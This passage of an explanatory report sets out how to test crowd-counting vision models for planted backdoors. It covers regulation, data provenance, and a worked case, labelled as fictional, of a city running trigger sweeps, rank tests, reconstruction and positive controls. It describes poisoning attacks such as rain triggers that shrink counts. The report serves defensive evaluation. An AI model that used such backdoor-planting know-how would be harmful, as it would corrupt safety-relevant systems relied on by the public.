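For a counting model, where lower error is better, the second factor could be the mean absolute error before the repair divided by the error after it. Pruning raised the error of Sun and colleagues' backdoored CSRNet from 92.41 to 415.55 people, so the factor would be 0.22, and the fidelity could not have exceeded that even if pruning had removed the backdoor completely.

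Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. A developer who repairs a counting model should therefore test it again as a new release candidate.

### What the rules ask for

TrojAI produced methods and test data, not a legal standard. Its final report recommends that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a general guide to attacks on machine learning, including poisoning, and ways to reduce the risk. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance, and a developer can use its vocabulary in a test report.

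Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, will require high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The article doesn't prescribe a particular scanner, poisoning rate or pass mark. A developer could cite a trigger sweep or controls on who can edit the training data as part of its case that it has met the requirement.

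The Act's main high-risk categories are safety components of certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the management of road traffic. Counting people doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. A vehicle counter that helps to prevent collisions at a junction might qualify, but a camera that counts a shop's customers almost certainly wouldn't. A stadium counter that controls when the gates close is harder to classify, because its status depends on its exact function and the product it belongs to. The Act leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles, including built-in driver monitors, to vehicle-approval law.

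It is easy to confuse the lack of a legal requirement to test for backdoors with a lack of testing. When a developer says nothing about backdoors, three conclusions are possible, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | The laws and contracts that apply to the model don't demand a backdoor test | The developer ran one anyway |
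| No published evidence | A search of the model card, manuals and test reports finds no result | The developer has an unpublished result |
| No testing | The developer confirms it, or complete test records contain no such test | The model is clean |

A model card, the short document that many developers publish with a model, may give only the clean error and leave out security tests. This omission supports the middle conclusion at most. A vague claim such as "tested for security" isn't much more useful, because the developer may have tested only the server or the login page. A buyer needs to know which model file the developer tested, which triggers it tried, and whether the test found the backdoors in the positive controls.

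### Controlling the data instead of scanning the model

For counting models, controlling where the data and weights come from may give better protection than any current scanner. These provenance controls record the source of each image and annotation, who changed them, and which pre-trained weights the developer started from. They don't depend on guessing the trigger or on whether the attacker chose a fixed or a proportional target.

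Reese and colleagues doubt that anyone can check all the training data of a modern AI system, some of which comes from the open internet. Crowd-counting datasets are often far smaller. ShanghaiTech B has 400 training images, and Sun and colleagues poisoned 20 of them in their lightest attack. If a reviewer picks 60 images at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is about 96 per cent.

How easily a reviewer notices the altered annotations depends on the target ratio. With a ratio of 0.2, four-fifths of the heads in a poisoned image have no mark, which is obvious when the annotations are displayed on the image. A ratio of 1.2 adds only one false mark for every five real ones, which may look like ordinary carelessness in a dense crowd. A second person who counts the same images without seeing the first annotations is more likely to find the discrepancy. Neither check would catch a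 clean-label attack like the one in Gulyás's head-pose experiments, where every annotation is correct and only the images carry the trigger.

Data checks also miss changes to the weights. A developer can detect later edits by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file, as soon as training ends. If someone then changes the file, its hash will no longer match. A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was clean, because a backdoor could already have come from the data, software or pre-trained weights used to make it.

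A developer who trains its own counter can inspect all of this and retrain from trusted data if something looks wrong, but a buyer usually can't. Even if the supplier provides a list of datasets and a matching hash, the buyer has no independent way to confirm that the training run used those datasets. The supplier may not know that a public dataset was poisoned, or may deliberately leave it off the list.

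This is the situation that TrojAI was meant to address, but no results have been published for its scanners on density-map counters. Besides the finished file, a buyer can ask for the training data and code, or at least for reference models trained the same way on data that the buyer trusts. With the data and code, the buyer can retrain the counter and compare the two versions. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can only run sweeps and an experimental reconstruction, and a clean result from either is much weaker evidence than an independent check of the model's training.

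## A worked assessment of one crowd counter

Suppose a city buys a density-map counter for the cameras above its station square. The supplier hands over the weights and names the architecture, but keeps the training data. City staff have taken 200 photographs with the same cameras and marked every head, so the city trusts those annotations. Before switching the counter on, the city wants to know whether the model has a backdoor.

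The case is fictional, and so are its results. The procedure is an illustration assembled from published tests, not an established standard, and nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on a real counter. It has five steps:

1. Check the model's counts on clean images.
2. Sweep 36 candidate triggers.
3. Search for an unknown trigger by reconstruction.
4. Put positive controls through the same tests.
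5. Decide, using rules written down before step 1.

Much of the work comes before the city reads any results, because it has to fix its settings before it sees how the candidate behaves. It first trains 19 reference models and 40 positive controls. All have the candidate's architecture and start from 400 public street photographs whose annotations staff have checked. At three hours per model, the 59 models take 177 hours, or about a week on one graphics processor. The city also sets aside 50 of its 200 photographs to confirm any striking result, which leaves 150 for the tests.

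The clean-output check is quick. The candidate's average count ratio is 0.97, within the references' range of 0.88 to 1.06, and it shows no unusual error in sparse or dense scenes. If it had miscounted ordinary scenes badly, the city could have rejected it then and skipped the remaining tests.

### Thirty-six chances of a false alarm

The sweep covers six families of alteration: rain, snow, haze, stripes, a brightness ramp and a patch. Each has three strengths and two variants, such as upright and slanted rain. For each of the 36 conditions, the city divides a model's total count on the altered photographs by its total on the originals.

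The candidate counts 120 people per clean photograph on average. For each family, the table shows the condition where the candidate differed most from the references. The standardised shift is the candidate's relative count minus the references' mean, divided by the references' standard deviation (SD).

| Condition | Candidate's mean count | Relative to clean | References' mean | References' SD | Standardised shift |
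|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted rain, strong | 93 | 0.775 | 0.91 | 0.05 | −2.7 |
| Fine snow, strong | 99 | 0.825 | 0.89 | 0.05 | −1.3 |
| Even haze, strong | 72 | 0.600 | 0.67 | 0.07 | −1.0 |
| Vertical stripes, medium | 114 | 0.950 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −2.5 |
| Ramp from the left, strong | 126 | 1.050 | 1.01 | 0.03 | +1.3 |
| Large patch | 117 | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.5 |

If the responses follow a normal distribution, an unpoisoned model has a 5 per cent chance in any one condition of falling more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean of 19 references. An evaluator who checked each condition separately would therefore report rain and stripes as suspicious triggers.

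But 36 checks with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produce 1.8 false alarms on average. If the conditions are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84.

So 84 per cent of clean models would look suspicious somewhere in the sweep. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the conditions aren't independent (a model that reacts to strong rain will probably react to medium rain too), but it can still be high. *Global envelope tests for spatial processes* (Myllymäki, Mrkvička and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in the study of point patterns, where researchers compare a measured curve with simulated ones at many distances. In its example, a check with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate at any single distance had an estimated rate of 36 per cent over the whole curve.

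### One test for the whole sweep

Their remedy is to reduce each curve to its single most extreme value and rank those values. The city can do the same with its sweep. For each of the 20 models, it computes the standardised shift in all 36 conditions against the mean and standard deviation of the other 19 models, then keeps only the largest one, ignoring its sign:

u = max |relative count − mean of the others| / SD of the others.

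The candidate's u is 2.7, from the rain condition. Twelve of the references have smaller values and seven have larger ones, up to 3.9, so the candidate ranks eighth out of 20. A clean model trained like the references would rank eighth or higher 40 per cent of the time, so the sweep gives no reason for alarm. Two suspicious triggers is about the number expected by chance.

The city needs to score all 20 models the same way. If it scored each reference against a group of 19 that included that reference, none could score above 4.1, because an outlier increases the standard deviation that its own score is divided by. The candidate's score would have no such limit, so the comparison would be biased against it.

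The ranking also shows how large a shift the sweep can detect. To rank first, the candidate would have needed a u above 3.9. Under strong slanted rain, that means a relative count below 0.91 − 3.9 × 0.05, or about 0.72. The threshold is 0.92 under medium stripes, where the references agree closely, and 0.40 under strong haze, where they disagree so much that a backdoor that halved the count might not stand out.

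If the candidate had ranked first, the city would have repeated the test on its 50 reserved photographs. The repeat would have guarded against an effect specific to the first 150 photographs, but not against chance differences between the 20 models.

### Why 19 references is the minimum

The probability that goes with a rank is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1),

where m is the number of references and b is the number that score at least as high as the candidate. If the candidate beats them all, b is 0 and p is 1/(m + 1). Five references can give 0.17 at best, 18 can give 0.053, and 19 can just reach 0.05. A test at the usual 5 per cent level therefore needs at least 19, however extreme the candidate's response is.

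Using b/m instead would give a p of zero with any number of references. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this is dangerous when there are many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p of exactly zero even if none of them matters. Correcting for multiple testing can't remove those 30, because zero times any number is zero.

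Testing the conditions separately and correcting for their number would take far longer. The standard (Bonferroni) correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by 36, and a rank test needs at least 719 references to reach that level. Training them at three hours each would take 90 days, compared with 57 hours for 19 references.

Nineteen references is still a bare minimum, because the candidate has to rank above all of them to be flagged, so one clean reference with an odd sensitivity to haze could hide a real backdoor. With 99 references, the candidate only has to be among the top five, and training the references takes 12 days. Myllymäki and colleagues give 99 and 199 as popular choices for tests of this kind.

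A poisoned reference would have the same effect as an unusually sensitive one. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses a closely related rank test and explains why outliers in the reference set make that test raise too few alarms.

The weakest part of the comparison is the assumption that a clean candidate would be interchangeable with the references. According to *GET* (2019), which describes software for these tests, the tests work for any list of results as long as the tester can generate cases with nothing unusual going on. The city's references are such cases, but they come from the city's own training runs, while the candidate comes from the supplier's. A first-place rank would show that the candidate behaves differently from these 19 models, but the cause could be either a backdoor or training images taken in different weather.

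### Adding the reconstruction

For the third step, the city uses the ratio-based search, with one overlay for all images and target ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 3. Running it on all 20 models takes 80 searches, or about 21 hours at DRMGuard's speed. The city has only 150 photographs, which is a concern because false alarms rose when Du and colleagues used fewer clean images.

The references need changes of 4.1 to 7.8 per cent of the total pixel value to reach a ratio of 0.2. The candidate needs 5.0 per cent, which is unremarkable.

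Running the sweep and the reconstruction as separate tests, each at 5 per cent, could raise the overall false-alarm rate to 10 per cent. To avoid this, the city decided beforehand to add the four reconstruction results to the 36 from the sweep and rank the models once on all 40. One reference model moves above the candidate, whose largest value is still 2.7, so the candidate now ranks ninth and the final p is 0.45.

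### What the positive controls reveal

To find out what the tests would have missed, the city puts each positive control in the candidate's place among the 19 references and reruns both tests with the same settings.

It trains ten controls for each of four backdoors, with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. For the rain trigger it follows Sun and colleagues, who blended a rain picture with the photograph in a 3:7 ratio. The other triggers are a faint cartoon over the whole frame and a warp, which is combined with training that teaches the network to ignore similar warps.

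| Planted backdoor | Controls flagged, out of 10 | Exact 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, target ratio 0.2 | 10 | 69–100% |
| Rain, target ratio 0.8 | 1 | 0.3–45% |
| Faint cartoon, target ratio 0.2 | 4 | 12–74% |
| Warp, target ratio 0.2 | 0 | 0–31% |

The tests catch a rain trigger that hides four-fifths of the crowd but are nearly useless against one that hides a fifth. The weaker trigger leaves 0.8 of the count, well above the 0.72 at which rain would raise an alarm. Its detection rate of one in ten is hardly better than the one in 20 that clean models would produce. The cartoon wasn't in the sweep, so its four detections came from the reconstruction. Both tests missed the warp because the sweep has no warps and a single overlay can't represent one.

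Without the last three rows, the city might have reported that its tests found every planted backdoor. Even with those rows, the controls measure detection only for these four backdoors, not for a trigger made of real objects, poisoned images with correct annotations, or an attacker who knows how the city tests.

Published evaluations often have the same limitation. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Most evaluations used simple, visible patches, and researchers rarely tried attacks that leave the labels correct or attackers who know the defence. Researchers evaluated more than 73 per cent of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of the defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. An evaluator who chooses only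 easy controls will likewise overestimate how well a backdoor test works.

### How much ten models can show

The intervals in the table show the range of detection rates compatible with each result. If the true rate were 69 per cent, the probability of catching all ten controls would be 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5 per cent. Lower rates make ten out of ten even less likely, so 69 per cent is the lower end of the 95 per cent interval.

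The same calculation applies to published scanners. DRMGuard raised one false alarm among ten clean gaze models, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The larger test by Du and colleagues had 29 detections among 30 backdoored models, giving an interval of 83–99.9 per cent, and five false alarms among 30 clean models, giving an interval of 6–35 per cent.

These ranges account only for chance in a small sample. They apply only if the next model resembles the ones in the experiment, and a crowd counter doesn't resemble a gaze model.

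Narrow intervals take a lot of training. For the lower end of the interval to reach 95 per cent, the city would have to detect all 72 of 72 controls, which would take nine days of computing for one kind of backdoor.

### What an alarm would mean

Suppose the candidate had been less lucky and a scanner had flagged it. As with TrojAI's scanners, the meaning of an alarm depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows for models like this one. Assume that 1 per cent of such models are poisoned, that the scanner catches all of them, and that it flags 10 per cent of clean models. The chance that a flagged model is poisoned is

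0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.092,

or about 9 per cent.

Even this answer is less certain than it looks, because the 10 per cent false-alarm rate might come from only ten clean models. At the lower end of the rate's interval, 0.3 per cent, a flagged model would have about an 80 per cent chance of being poisoned, but at the upper end, 45 per cent, the chance would be about 2 per cent. Testing more clean models would narrow that range more than finding another detection or two.

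A second flag, from another scanner with the same error rates, would raise the 9 per cent to 50 per cent if the two scanners' mistakes were independent, but they usually aren't. A clean counter that performs unusually badly in rain could easily fail both a sweep and a reconstruction.

A pass changes the odds even less. If the city's tests catch half of the backdoors an attacker might realistically plant and wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean models, a pass lowers the chance that the model has a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

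### The city's decision

Before testing, the city wrote down what it would do with each result. If the candidate ranked first and the effect repeated on the reserved photographs, the city would withhold the model and ask the supplier for the training data. If the detection interval for a backdoor's controls started below 50 per cent, the city would treat a pass as inconclusive for that backdoor.

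By these rules, the candidate passes the test for rain triggers that hide most of the crowd. The result is inconclusive for the other three backdoors. The city decides to use the counter for visitor statistics, where an occasional large error does little harm, but not to rely on it alone to decide when to close the station gates.

The sweep gives another reason for that restriction. In strong haze, the candidate's count falls by 40 per cent. This raised no alarm because the clean references' counts fall by a third on average. Comparing a model with references can reveal unusual behaviour, but a counter that misses two people in five is unsafe for crowd control even if every other model does the same.

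### If the city can see only outputs

If the supplier instead offered the counter as an online service that returned one number per photograph and didn't disclose the architecture, the city could still run the clean-output check and the sweep. It would lose the density maps, so it couldn't see whether the counter missed people in one corner or across the whole scene. It also couldn't compute the gradients that the reconstruction needs.

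*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger search designed for roughly this situation, in which a developer has a few clean images and can run the model but not look inside it. The search begins with a random trigger from a broad family, such as patches, blended overlays, filters or warps. It then makes a small random change, tests the new trigger on a batch of images, and keeps the change if the trigger works better. Early on, it also keeps some changes that make the trigger worse, so it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one. This technique, simulated annealing, needs only the model's outputs.

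Popovic and colleagues built their method for classifiers and had to replace the attack success rate with a smoothed version, because a slightly better trigger rarely flips a label. A counter may be easier to test this way, since its output already changes by small amounts. The city could score each trigger by how close it brings the counts to a target ratio, though nobody appears to have tried this on a counter. With 2,000 steps and 20 photographs per step, four target ratios would take 160,000 predictions, or about four and a half hours at ten photographs a second.

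Losing the reference models is a bigger problem. Clean counters of different architectures respond to rain quite differently, so without knowing the architecture, the city can't train comparable models, rank the counter against them or compute p. Popovic and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating any highly effective trigger as a vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it. The city can adopt a similar rule and reject the service if a faint overlay that leaves the crowd visible cuts the count by more than half.

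The supplier of an online service can also replace the model at any time after the test, and the city has no file whose hash it could check. The city can upload the same 20 photographs every week and look for changed counts, but a new backdoor might not change any of those counts.

### A sample report

The assessment report should show what the city tried and what it could have missed. Abad and colleagues also criticise papers on backdoor defences for seldom reporting how much computing their methods need, so the sample report includes this. The last column shows how the report would change for the online service.

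| Item | With the weights | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The delivered weights file, identified by its hash | The online service on the dates of the test |
| Access | Weights, architecture and 200 annotated photographs; no training data | One count per uploaded photograph; 200 annotated photographs |
| References | 19, same architecture, trained on 400 checked street photographs | None comparable |
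| Triggers tried | Rain, snow, haze, stripes, ramp and patch in 36 conditions; reconstruction of one overlay for ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 3 | The same 36 conditions; annealing search over blended overlays for the same ratios |
| Smallest detectable shift | Relative count below 0.72 in strong slanted rain, 0.92 with medium stripes, 0.40 in strong haze | Unknown; the city rejects any drop of more than half under a faint overlay |
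| Result | Ninth most unusual of 20 models, p = 0.45; no alarm | Largest drop 40%, in strong haze; the search found no faint overlay that halves the count |
| Positive controls flagged | Rain at 0.2, 10 of 10; rain at 0.8, 1 of 10; cartoon, 4 of 10; warp, 0 of 10 | None with the service's architecture |
| Untested cases | Physical objects, poisoned images with correct annotations, triggers that remove a fixed number of people, attackers who know the tests | All of these, warps, and any later version of the service |
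| Computing | 177 hours of training, 21 hours of reconstruction for the candidate and references, and further searches on the controls | About 4.5 hours of queries for the search |
| Permitted use | Visitor statistics; no unsupervised control of the gates | Visitor statistics, with weekly repeat checks |
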